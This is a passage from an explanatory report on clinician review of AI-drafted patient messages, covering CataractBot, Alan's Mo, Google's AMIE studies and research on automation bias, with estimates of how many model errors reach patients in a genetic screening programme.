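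Saving time on each draft matters less in a genetic screening programme because there are few positive results to report. In Our DNA SC had 800 by July 2025, or about 18 a month. If a draft saved 1.1 minutes on each result, the programme would save 20 minutes a month. The small numbers also make thorough review practical. A counsellor who spent 15 minutes checking each result message would need four and a half hours a month. If each patient then asked five questions and the counsellor spent five minutes on each drafted answer, that would add seven and a half hours.

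Reviewing each draft would make patients wait longer for answers. Someone who opens a BRCA1 result on a Friday evening might get no answer until Monday, whereas an unreviewed chatbot would answer at once. A programme could compromise by letting the patient read scripted text immediately, as in the hybrid designs, and having a counsellor review whatever the model writes about her own situation. The purpose of the drafts would then be to help counsellors give fuller or clearer answers, and the programme would have to test whether they do.

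### Turning edits into better prompts

Every correction a clinician makes is evidence about the prompt. If several counsellors keep adding the same sentence about the free first appointment, changing the prompt once would spare them that work and protect patients whose reviewer doesn't notice the sentence is missing.

A few hospitals have used reviews of drafts to revise the prompt, with mixed results. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues include in their review, clinicians could mark each draft with a thumbs up or thumbs down. After the team revised the prompt, thumbs-down marks fell, but clinicians used the drafts no more than before. Use later rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but nurses had joined the pilot by then. Yan and colleagues had five physicians and five patient advisers judge drafts between revisions of the prompt. The physicians then accepted more of the drafts,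 and the patients reported better tone and quality. In Colorado, adding the clinician's latest assessment and plan to the prompt made some of the replies useful.

At NYU, staff used 12% of drafts before the team refined its prompts and 20% afterwards. Staff also had more time to get used to the tool, so the refined prompts may not explain the whole increase. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones, so a single prompt will probably disappoint one of the two groups.

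The Groningen hospital did not change its prompts after launch, and clinicians could not see them. The researchers had every draft and the message the clinician finally sent. Comparing the two would have shown what oncology clinicians kept changing, but the researchers measured only how much of the draft text was kept. An agreement with Epic also prevented them from publishing the prompts, so nobody outside could suggest improvements. In the Stanford result-comment pilot, clinicians asked for more context from recent visit notes and for drafts that update as new results arrive. Shah and colleagues recommend these changes but do not report testing a revised prompt.

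Edits alone are also hard to interpret. A clinician who starts from a blank page leaves no explanation, and one who rewrites a sentence may be correcting a fact or changing the style. Clinicians could give a reason with one click in the record system: wrong fact, missing fact, wrong for this patient, tone or length. A named person would read these reports every week, starting with the factual errors, and decide whether the fault lay in the prompt, the chart data or the source documents. Clinicians differ so much in how they write that one doctor's dislike of bullet points should not change everyone's prompt. A credible report of a dangerous error should lead to an investigation even if only one clinician makes it.

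The number of medical corrections per hundred drafts is a better main measure of success than the share of drafts accepted. Acceptance can rise because the drafts have improved or because clinicians have stopped reading them closely, and a prompt revised to raise it may produce text that is pleasant but wrong. Someone other than the original reviewer should also recheck a random sample of the drafts sent unchanged, because the log does not show whether the clinician checked them for errors.

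## Experts checking answers during or after the conversation

Patients have to wait when clinicians review every draft before sending it. At Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, a doctor may see about 50 patients and perform ten cataract operations in a day. Patients who can't get an answer often turn to friends or the internet. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024) describes the hospital's solution, a chatbot that answers at once and has an expert check the answer later.

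Other organisations have involved doctors more directly in the conversation. At the French insurer Alan, doctors rate a chatbot's messages while the patient is still chatting, and at a Boston hospital, physicians watched whole conversations live. Google has tested a system that questions the patient freely but gives no personal advice until a physician approves it.

### How CataractBot handles a question

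Microsoft researchers built CataractBot with the hospital's staff. Patients and the relatives who look after them can message it on WhatsApp in any of five languages by typing, sending a voice message or tapping a suggested question.

1. The software sorts the message into medical question, logistical question or small talk.
2. It searches a knowledge base that hospital staff put together, and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. If it finds nothing useful, the bot replies that it doesn't know. The answer arrives after about nine seconds with a mark showing that no expert has verified it.
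3. The patient's own surgeon receives the question, the answer and some basic facts about the patient, and the bot asks, "Is the answer accurate and complete?" Logistical questions go to a patient coordinator instead.
4. If the expert taps "Yes", the patient gets a notice that the answer is verified. If the expert taps "No", the patient gets a notice to wait for a correction. The expert types the correction, in shorthand if that is quicker, and the model merges it with the first answer and sends the patient the new version.
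5. If the expert hasn't responded after three hours, the software also sends the question to a second expert. After six hours it reminds both of them, and three times a day it sends them a list of everything overdue.
6. A senior cataract surgeon reads the checked answers, chooses which ones to add to the knowledge base, and edits them if necessary.

The designers chose not to connect the bot to patients' records, because they feared that the model might leak personal details. As a result, it can explain how to prepare for surgery but can't tell a patient when her operation is.

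### Twenty-four weeks of questions

Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) studied 24 weeks of the bot's message logs in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*. The hospital signed up 550 people, of whom 318 sent a total of 1,992 messages, including 1,797 questions for the experts to check. Five doctors and two coordinators did the checking.

The abstract reports that experts rated 84.52% of the medical answers as accurate. This percentage leaves out answers on which no expert gave a verdict. The counts behind it follow from the paper's other figures:

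| Type of question | Answers | "Yes" | "No", then a correction | "No", but no correction | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1,268 | 1,065 | 187 | 8 | 8 |
| Logistical | 529 | 282 | 114 | 10 | 123 |
| Both | 1,797 | 1,347 | 301 | 18 | 131 |

Experts neither confirmed nor corrected 1.26% of the medical answers and 25.14% of the logistical ones. They confirmed only 53% of all the logistical answers, or 69.46% of those they judged, which is the figure given in the paper.

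Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports the overall share of "Yes" verdicts as 75.96%, but 1,347 out of 1,797 is 74.96%. The introduction gives the share of corrections that added new information as 76.08%, but the results give 65.85% for medical answers and 30.45% for logistical ones, which cannot average to 76%. These discrepancies don't change the main findings.

In 45% of cases where the expert answered "No", the bot had said "I don't know", so a "No" didn't always mean that the bot had made a mistake. Factual corrections made up about 8% of the corrections to medical answers, or roughly 15 in 24 weeks, and most of those reflected a doctor's personal preference. Sachdeva and colleagues found only five hallucinations (statements the model had made up). In one, a patient wrote only "Reports?", and the bot replied that the surgical team already had the patient's test reports.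 It had no basis for saying this, and a patient who believed it might have left at home a report that the team didn't have.

The answers seem to have improved over time. Experts marked 65.60% of all answers as accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. The growing knowledge base probably explains part of this rise of 19 percentage points. But the share of "I don't know" replies fell by only about eight points, so fewer gaps in the knowledge base can't explain all of it. Experts may also have become more willing to tap "Yes" as they got used to the bot, and there was no comparison group to test this.

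### Why the checks took so long

Experts took 160 minutes on average to verify an answer. Many answers took longer, because 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones went to a second expert, which happened only after three hours.

The delays arose because experts were in the operating theatre or with other patients when questions arrived, not because they lacked the hours to check answers. They sent corrections an average of 1.6 minutes after tapping "No", so all 301 corrections took about eight hours. If they also spent half a minute reading each of the 1,666 answers they judged, that would add 14 hours. The total would be 22 hours over 24 weeks, or less than an hour a week for the whole team. Both papers on the bot date from 2024, and a current model might write better answers, but surgeons would still be just as busy when questions arrived.

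The experts also had little reason to answer questions about one particular patient, because telling one family when to arrive would not save them work later, as adding a general correction to the knowledge base could. Of the neglected logistical questions, 78% came in on the day before surgery, when the hospital was supposed to phone families with the schedule. These families were the least likely to get a quick reply, though it probably mattered more to them than to most. One relative asked when to come to the hospital, then tapped nine related questions in search of an answer.

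### What the doctor's check misses

Patients can act on an answer before anyone has checked it. When someone asked whether a patient could eat oily food after surgery, the bot advised keeping to the usual diet. The doctor disagreed, because oily food can cause coughing, which strains the eyes. The patient could already have eaten dinner during the wait of nearly three hours. The unverified mark gives some warning, but patients also learn from it that a doctor will check the answer. In the pilot study by Ramjee and colleagues, patients and relatives said they trusted the system because doctors verified its answers. Some may therefore trust an answer that no doctor has read yet.

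The expert also never sees the merged correction. The designers left out this final check to save experts' time, and the researchers found that the model had properly merged all 60 corrections they examined at random. By the upper-bound calculation used for the South Carolina answers, the error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or 15 of the 301 corrections. For example, the bot might tell a patient to wait 10 days, and the doctor might type "no, 2 wks". If the model then wrote "wait 10 days to 2 weeks", the patient would take this as the doctor's own advice. Showing the doctor's exact words below the new answer would guard against this without adding a click for the doctor.

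Doctors' disagreements also entered the knowledge base. One doctor verified an answer saying that patients could wash their hair 10 days after surgery. Another corrected it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added the correction to the knowledge base. The bot then told some patients "10 days", others "2 weeks" and others "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences. The senior surgeon also received overdue medical questions, so the hospital relied on one person for two of its safeguards.

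Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the knowledge base, so that patients get their own surgeon's advice. This would work for hair washing, where several answers are acceptable, but it would be a poor solution for genetic screening. Two people with the same MLH1 variant and similar histories should not get different colonoscopy intervals just because they have different counsellors. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, handles disagreement by having several nurse-midwives vote on an answer when the bot can't give one.

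CataractBot also couldn't pass a patient's reply back to the expert. About 9% of corrections included a question for the patient, such as a request for their hospital number. When patients sent the number, the bot treated it as a new question and replied that it had no answer. A genetic counsellor who needs to ask whether the other parent carries a variant would have the same problem.

### Fifteen minutes to rate each message

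Alan runs a chat service where members can message a doctor. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot that combines several companies' language models. In *Conversational Medical AI*, Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for Alan, report on three weeks of Mo's use that autumn.

At the start of a chat, Mo restates the patient's concern and asks whether the patient wants to begin with Mo or wait for a doctor. A general practitioner (GP) must then rate every message from Mo within 15 minutes. The lowest rating hides the message from the patient and requires the GP to take over. The GP can also stop Mo at any time, and Mo cannot rejoin the chat. When the chat ends, the GP reads all of it and writes to the patient to confirm Mo's advice or add to it.

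The software kept Mo out of 640 of the 1,566 conversations that patients started, because these concerned insurance or paperwork or showed signs of mental distress. From the remaining 926, the researchers randomly chose 474 patients to be offered Mo. Of these, 340 accepted and 298 finished the conversation. GPs rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid three more. They found a potentially dangerous inaccuracy in one finished conversation but judged no conversation dangerous overall.

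Although 15 minutes is a short deadline for a doctor, it is a long time in a chat. Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients replied to their provider in 1.1 minutes, so they could exchange about 11 rounds of messages before the GP had to rate the first message. Mo sent only about four messages per conversation, so many chats could have ended by then. Hiding a message after the patient has read it is also of limited use.

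The GP's message at the end is therefore the more important safeguard. It gives the patient a correction soon after the chat, in a doctor's own words, and she can reply to it. A CataractBot user might never hear from an expert if the answer to their question went unverified.

Alan could offer this because it already had GPs on duty from 7 am to midnight. In the comparison group, which had no access to Mo, the GPs typically replied in 4.8 minutes, so Mo saved patients only a few minutes per message. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5), but only about a fifth of all patients gave a rating. Lizée and colleagues leave the effect on doctors' workload to future research. Mo might reduce how much doctors type, but doctors still have to read every message, judge it and write to the patient.

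### A physician watching the whole conversation

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system that asks about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it with patients of a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). They released their results as a preprint in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

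Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician joined each patient on a video call, helped with any technical problems, and then watched the chat on the patient's shared screen without being visible. The physician had to stop the chat for any of these reasons:

- The patient or someone else was at immediate risk of harm.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant distress.
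- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The supervising physician saw each message on the shared screen as the patient received it, so couldn't hold any back. After the chat, the physician spoke to the patient on the same call, addressed their concerns and corrected any errors. A different clinician, who had access to the transcript and a summary, then saw the patient at the appointment.

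Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 finished it and 98 went on to their appointments. The supervisors stopped none of these 98 conversations. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, an account of the *Lancet* article, mentions one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

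The preprint had described only three such cases. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. In another, the supervisor explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had described a past operation as if it were still to come. It is unclear why the number rose between the two versions, but the researchers may have counted smaller clarifications the second time.

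None of the 98 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The six corrections or clarifications are more informative for a hospital deciding whether it needs supervisors. They occurred in 6% of the conversations, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 2% to 13%. Two of the three cases in the preprint concerned possible emergencies. Without a supervisor, those patients might have waited days for an appointment without knowing which symptoms should send them to hospital.

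The patients in the study were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or who had booked about their mental health. Two chats still ended early, one because of a pregnancy-related concern and the other because of a mental health concern. The researchers recorded these as exclusions, not safety stops. A hospital offering AMIE routinely would have to handle such conversations.

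A correct statement can also cause harm that the stopping rules don't catch. According to TechTarget, one clinician noticed that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis. AMIE presented its diagnoses tentatively, but its first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in only 55 of the 98 cases. The other 43 patients could have worried for up to five days about a first suggestion that turned out to be wrong. An accurate answer could frighten Anna, the invented patient with an unexpected BRCA1 result, just as much, and a supervisor who sees only what she types might not notice.

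### What live supervision costs

The Boston study required a physician to supervise each conversation from start to finish, and seven physicians shared the work. If setting up, chatting and debriefing took 40 minutes per patient, the 100 completed chats would have taken about 67 hours of physicians' time. The supervisors said that older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe. The supervisors also said that they mostly observed once a chat was under way.

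Live supervision also limits who can take part. Patients had to book a time and share the screen of a laptop or desktop computer, so a woman who reads her result on her phone late at night could not use such a service. About 6% of patients dropped out after starting because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study protocol.

The clinic's own doctors were a less reliable second check. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. For those patients, the supervisor may have been the only clinician to see what AMIE had written in time to correct it.

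*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) compares this arrangement to the close supervision of doctors in training. Hospitals watch trainees most closely at the beginning, which suggests using this arrangement when a system is first introduced. Brodeur and colleagues similarly paused their study after the first ten patients, read all the transcripts, and continued only once they were satisfied that the supervision was working.

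The two Google researchers also acknowledge that the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off with AMIE than with ordinary care. Google's parent company funded the work, according to Live Well News.

### Holding back advice until a physician approves it

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an earlier version of AMIE that does not need a live supervisor. It takes the patient's history but leaves any personal advice to a physician. Actors played the patients in 60 cases with AMIE, and again with two groups of clinicians who had to follow the same rules.

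One part of the system talks to the patient. Another checks each reply for personal advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite the reply up to three times. After the conversation, a third part writes a clinical note and drafts a message giving the patient a likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, then either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly.

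The researchers defined personal advice more carefully than the South Carolina team did in its prompt. Their definition covers a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, and a recommendation tailored to the patient's needs. A chatbot under this rule could still give general facts, such as the standard colonoscopy recommendations.

People still disagree about where general information ends and advice begins. Three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations agreed on only 80% of them. In the main test, the evaluating physician judged that AMIE had avoided personal advice in 90% of the 60 conversations. The other 10% were all borderline cases, including one in which AMIE had suggested that a patient keep a more detailed record of blood pressure readings. Primary care doctors found it harder to avoid giving advice and did so in only 72% of their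 conversations.

The reviewing physicians sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases and saw a clinically significant reason to change it in 45%. Other physicians compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found an improvement in about 7% of cases and a decline in 22%. They considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the cases.

Vedadi and colleagues suspect this is partly because the raters used scales designed for notes written by people. Reviewers were also good at correcting details that AMIE had made up or got wrong. These mistakes could be serious. In one note, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated its absence as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A reviewer who read only the note would have found this reasoning convincing, so reviewers also need the transcript.

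Reviewing a case took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a complete text consultation in an earlier study. That saving is worthwhile but smaller than one might expect, since AMIE had already done all the questioning. AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers found the work mentally demanding. Some also wanted an easier way to contact the patient, which a genetic counsellor would need if the draft depended on missing family history.

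### Delay, staff time and unchecked text

| System | When the expert checks | Delay before a check | Staff time | What reaches the patient unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CataractBot | After each answer | 160 minutes on average | Reading and a tap, plus 1.6 minutes for a correction | Every first answer and every merged correction |
| Alan's Mo | After each message, and again at the end | Up to 15 minutes | A GP reads every message and writes to the patient | Every message until the GP rates it |
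| AMIE in Boston | During the conversation | Seconds for a stop, or until the debrief for other corrections | A physician for the whole chat, the set-up and the debrief | Every message as it appears, including possible diagnoses |
| AMIE with approval | After the questions, before any advice | Until a physician is free (not tested with real patients) | About 60% of a text consultation | Questions, general information and any advice the software fails to block |

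Of these systems, only AMIE with approval is designed to withhold personal advice from the patient until an expert has checked it, so she has to wait. The others answer faster and rely on the expert to correct mistakes afterwards.

Checking answers after sending them doesn't necessarily save experts work. A counsellor would need seven and a half hours a month to check In Our DNA SC's drafted answers, whether she read them before or after the patient did. CataractBot's one-tap verification is quicker only if a doctor can judge an answer at a glance, which is easier for a question about oily food than for one about a relative's risk of cancer. Watching a 40-minute conversation live for each of In Our DNA SC's 18 or so monthly positive results would take 12 hours a month, and the counsellor would have to be free whenever a patient wanted to chat.

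### Deadlines for a genetic screening chatbot

CataractBot sends a question to a second expert if the first has not responded within three hours, and this deadline is the same for every question. A deadline based on how soon the patient could act on a wrong answer would be better.

A wrong colonoscopy interval is dangerous, but a counsellor could correct it the next working day because Josh can't have the procedure that night. An answer about inheritance is more urgent because Anna may phone her sister within minutes of reading it. For questions like hers, sending fixed text and then a counsellor-approved reply is safer than setting any deadline for correcting the chatbot's answer. If a patient mentions that she is pregnant, about to have surgery or unable to cope, the chatbot should alert a counsellor immediately and give her a number to call in the meantime.

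Escalating a question to a second expert works only if that expert is more likely to be free than the first. CataractBot's backup experts were also busy hospital staff, and 149 questions still went without a confirmed or corrected answer. A genetics programme could assign one counsellor to the chatbot each day, with a colleague who has no clinic that day as backup. If both miss the deadline, the chatbot should tell the patient that nobody has checked the answer and that she shouldn't rely on it. The programme should count every such case as a failure, even if the answer later proves correct.

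A patient who has closed the chat may never see a revised answer further down the page, so a correction should be sent as a new message. It should begin with what was wrong, for example, "Yesterday's answer said that your sons can't inherit the variant, but they can." If the patient hasn't opened a serious correction within a day, the counsellor should phone her.

The programme can avoid many of the longest delays by choosing when to give the news. Its staff already contact people with positive results, so they could do this on a weekday morning, when a counsellor is available for the next several hours, rather than on a Friday afternoon.

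A new chatbot could start under closer supervision than it will need later. Alan first offered Mo to its own employees, then to a small share of members with specially trained GPs, and then to half of its members. A genetics programme could have a counsellor watch the first conversations live, then move to checking each answer within 15 minutes, and allow longer delays only if the counsellors find few serious errors. A programme with 18 positive results a month would need more than five months to collect as many conversations as the Boston study had.

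## How often reviewers catch the model's errors

Expert review protects patients only if the reviewer notices the model's errors. A clinician reading a fluent, mostly correct draft may let through a sentence she would not have written. Automation bias is this tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Researchers usually measure it by giving clinicians some suggestions that contain errors and counting how many of those they accept.

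### Twenty physicians and four errors

Biro and colleagues tested this with drafted portal replies and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how they asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts. Four of the drafts had significant errors:

- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
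- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a generic reply about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes acid build up in the blood

Only five of the 20 physicians caught the mistake about the child. At least 13 missed each of the other three errors, and only one caught all four. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to a summary of the study, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

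Many physicians edited a draft without fixing its error. For each of the four drafts, at least 13 physicians missed the error but only seven to nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four must have edited it and left the error in. A hospital that counts only how often clinicians edit drafts could therefore think its review works better than it does. Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

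The study was small, so its estimates are rough. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could be from about 41% to 85%. The patients were also fictitious, and physicians may read more carefully when they know the patient who will receive the message.

Reviewers have done much better with dictated notes. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have found so many because errors were common and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

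### When a draft changes the clinician's advice

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, studied how drafts affect what physicians advise. They did the work in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, part of Mass General Brigham. GPT-4 generated 100 cases, each with a message from a cancer patient asking about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them for realism. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each message. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the messages in their usual way, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were acceptable to send.

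Two physicians assessed 56 of the drafts and the rest had one assessor each, making 156 assessments. In 11 of these (7.1%), the physician judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm if nobody edited it, and in one more (0.6%) a risk of death. The usual fault was misjudging how urgent the problem was. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one may make fewer of these mistakes. The article does not report how many of the dangerous drafts were still dangerous after editing, so the rate at which reviewers missed these errors is unknown.

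The edited replies are more relevant to reviewers today. The replies physicians wrote unaided averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were also similar in content to the drafts and clearly different from the unaided replies. The drafts were less likely than the unaided replies to tell patients to come in for an examination, and more likely to offer education and self-care advice. Physicians seem to have adopted GPT-4's assessment of the case rather than just using the draft to express their own.

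Physicians also agreed with each other more after seeing the drafts, with kappa rising from 0.10 to 0.52. Agreement alone can't show whether the drafts reminded them of the same good advice or they copied the same weak advice.

A randomised trial with real patients found no such shift. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who didn't, and found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. But these physicians saw the patient in a consultation, whereas someone reviewing a portal draft may have little information beyond the message and the record.

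### From mammograms to messages

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how much a wrong suggestion affects experts. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

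| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. But these figures probably overstate the effect in daily practice. The AI system was simulated and made far more errors than systems in clinical use, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The readings also had no consequences for patients.

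Experience protected readers more from the AI's errors in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

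Reviewing a letter differs from grading an image. A radiologist gives a single grade, so accepting a wrong suggestion makes the whole reading wrong, whereas a genetic counsellor may correct one sentence of a letter and overlook another. The radiologist also has the evidence on the screen, while the counsellor may have to look for it in the patient's record or a guideline and so be more tempted to trust the draft.

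The best evidence that the problem extends to text comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the drop on the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop could have been larger if everyone had read the advice.

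All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training didn't prevent the harm.

The trial supports the direction of the mammography results but not their size. A genetics programme should expect its reviewers to follow some wrong drafts, and it should measure how often this happens in its own letters.

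### How many errors reach patients

The miss rate is the share of erroneous drafts whose error the reviewer fails to correct. A programme can combine it with the model's error rate:

errors reaching patients = number of drafts × draft error rate × miss rate

Suppose that 5% of drafts contain an error and that reviewers miss two-thirds of these, as the physicians in Biro's study did. Of 10,000 drafts, 500 would contain an error and about 333 would reach patients uncorrected. The In Our DNA SC screening program has about 18 positive results a month. If each led to one result message and five answers, the program would produce about 108 drafts a month, and at the same rates three or four with errors would reach patients. CataractBot answers before a doctor checks, so every error reaches the patient and stays uncorrected until the doctor responds.

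| Situation | Draft error rate | Miss rate | Errors reaching patients per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 67% | 333 |
| Better reviewers | 5% | 33% | 167 |
| Better model | 2% | 67% | 133 |
| Better model, but reviewers stop catching errors | 2% | 100% | 200 |
| Very good reviewers | 5% | 12% | 60 |
| Better model, and very good reviewers who become careless | 1% | 80% | 80 |

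Halving either the model's error rate or the reviewers' miss rate halves the number of errors that reach patients, so it is better to work on whichever rate can be cut by the larger proportion. Reducing the model's error rate from 5% to 2% removes 60% of the errors. To match that with the same model, reviewers would have to catch about 73% of errors instead of 33%. Improving the prompt, the documents or the model is therefore likely to help more when the drafts have common, repeated faults. Better reviewing helps more with errors that no prompt can fix, such as a draft written without something the patient told her counsellor by phone the day before.

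The miss rate may also rise as the model improves. Biro's team suggested that "automation complacency increases with reliability", and that physicians became less alert because most drafts were sound. A counsellor who has read 50 good drafts in a row expects the next one to be good too. The remaining errors may be subtler, because developers will have fixed the obvious ones first. Both explanations are plausible, but none of the experiments above varied the error rate to test them.

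Reviewers may lose skill as well as attention. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, who look for growths called adenomas that can turn into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so something else may have changed between them.

If reviewers already miss two-thirds of errors, growing complacency can't cancel out a large improvement in the model. With a 2% error rate, at most 200 errors in 10,000 drafts can reach patients. But if reviewers start out very good, complacency can outweigh the improvement. If they miss 12% of errors at a 5% error rate, 60 errors per 10,000 drafts reach patients. If a better model then reduces the error rate to 1% but reviewers relax and miss 80% of errors, the number rises to 80.

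The formula leaves out errors that reviewers add. If they introduced errors into 1% of the 9,500 correct drafts, that would add 95 errors. In practice, physicians' edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than they improved them.

### A letter that leaves out the relatives

Suppose a model drafts this letter to Anna:

"Your test found a harmful change in the BRCA1 gene. The change raises your risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but it does not mean you have cancer. Please book your free appointment with a genetic counsellor, who will explain which checks you need."

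Every sentence in the letter is true, but it doesn't mention that each of her siblings has about a one-in-two chance of carrying the same variant and could be tested. A sister who doesn't know this could miss years of breast checks.

If the letter had said that brothers can't carry the variant, a counsellor would probably have stopped at that sentence. To notice the missing advice, she has to remember without a reminder what the letter should include. *For the record* explains this difference between correcting a false statement and recognising an omission.

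Omissions are common in other kinds of drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports accidental omissions in 18% of 356 AI-drafted visit notes and made-up statements in 11.5%. Potentially serious omissions (2%) and made-up statements (2.5%) were about equally rare. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes work by Asgari and colleagues, who examined 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a rate of made-up content of 1.47%.

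A breast screening study suggests how an omission misleads an expert. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten National Health Service readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have treated the absence of a flag as a sign that there was no cancer. Similarly, the oncologists in the Boston study often told patients to come in when they wrote their own replies, but they don't seem to have added that instruction to drafts that lacked it.

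Reviewers can miss visible errors too. In Biro's results, fifteen physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis, but at least 13 also missed the misspelt medicine, and at least 13 missed the outdated vaccine advice.

Advice as important as this belongs in fixed text, so that nobody has to notice its absence.

### Ways to catch more errors

Fixed text can't cover every question, so reviewers still need help with what the model writes.

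The most direct way to measure how often a programme's reviewers miss errors is to plant some. The software would occasionally show a counsellor a draft with a deliberate mistake, record whether she fixed it, and block the message from going out. Counsellors should be told about this in advance, and some of the planted mistakes should be omissions. Without such a test, the errors that reviewers miss can stay hidden. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial sepsis warning model used at hundreds of US hospitals. It missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, which became clear only when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays.

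Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate. If a counsellor missed 20 out of 100, the true miss rate would be between about 13% and 29%, whereas 20 planted errors would give the same wide range as Biro's study. The In Our DNA SC programme would have about 1,300 drafts a year, so 100 planted errors would mean roughly one for every 13 real drafts. Regular planting might also keep counsellors alert, but the experiments above used erroneous drafts only to measure reviewers' performance, not to test whether planting improves it.

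Showing the source of each statement could make checking easier. If the draft says that colonoscopies are due every one to two years, the counsellor could tap the sentence and see the passage it came from. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which indirectly suggests that sources would help. The same article warns that explanations of an AI's output don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A quotation from an approved document is safer than an explanation the model writes itself, provided the counsellor reads it. However, sources won't reveal omissions, because they are attached only to statements that appear in the draft.

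Checklists suit omissions better. The list for a positive result letter could ask where the draft covers these points:

- the gene and what the variant means
- the fact that the result is not a diagnosis
- the free counselling appointment
- the risk to relatives and how they can get tested
- whom to call with urgent worries

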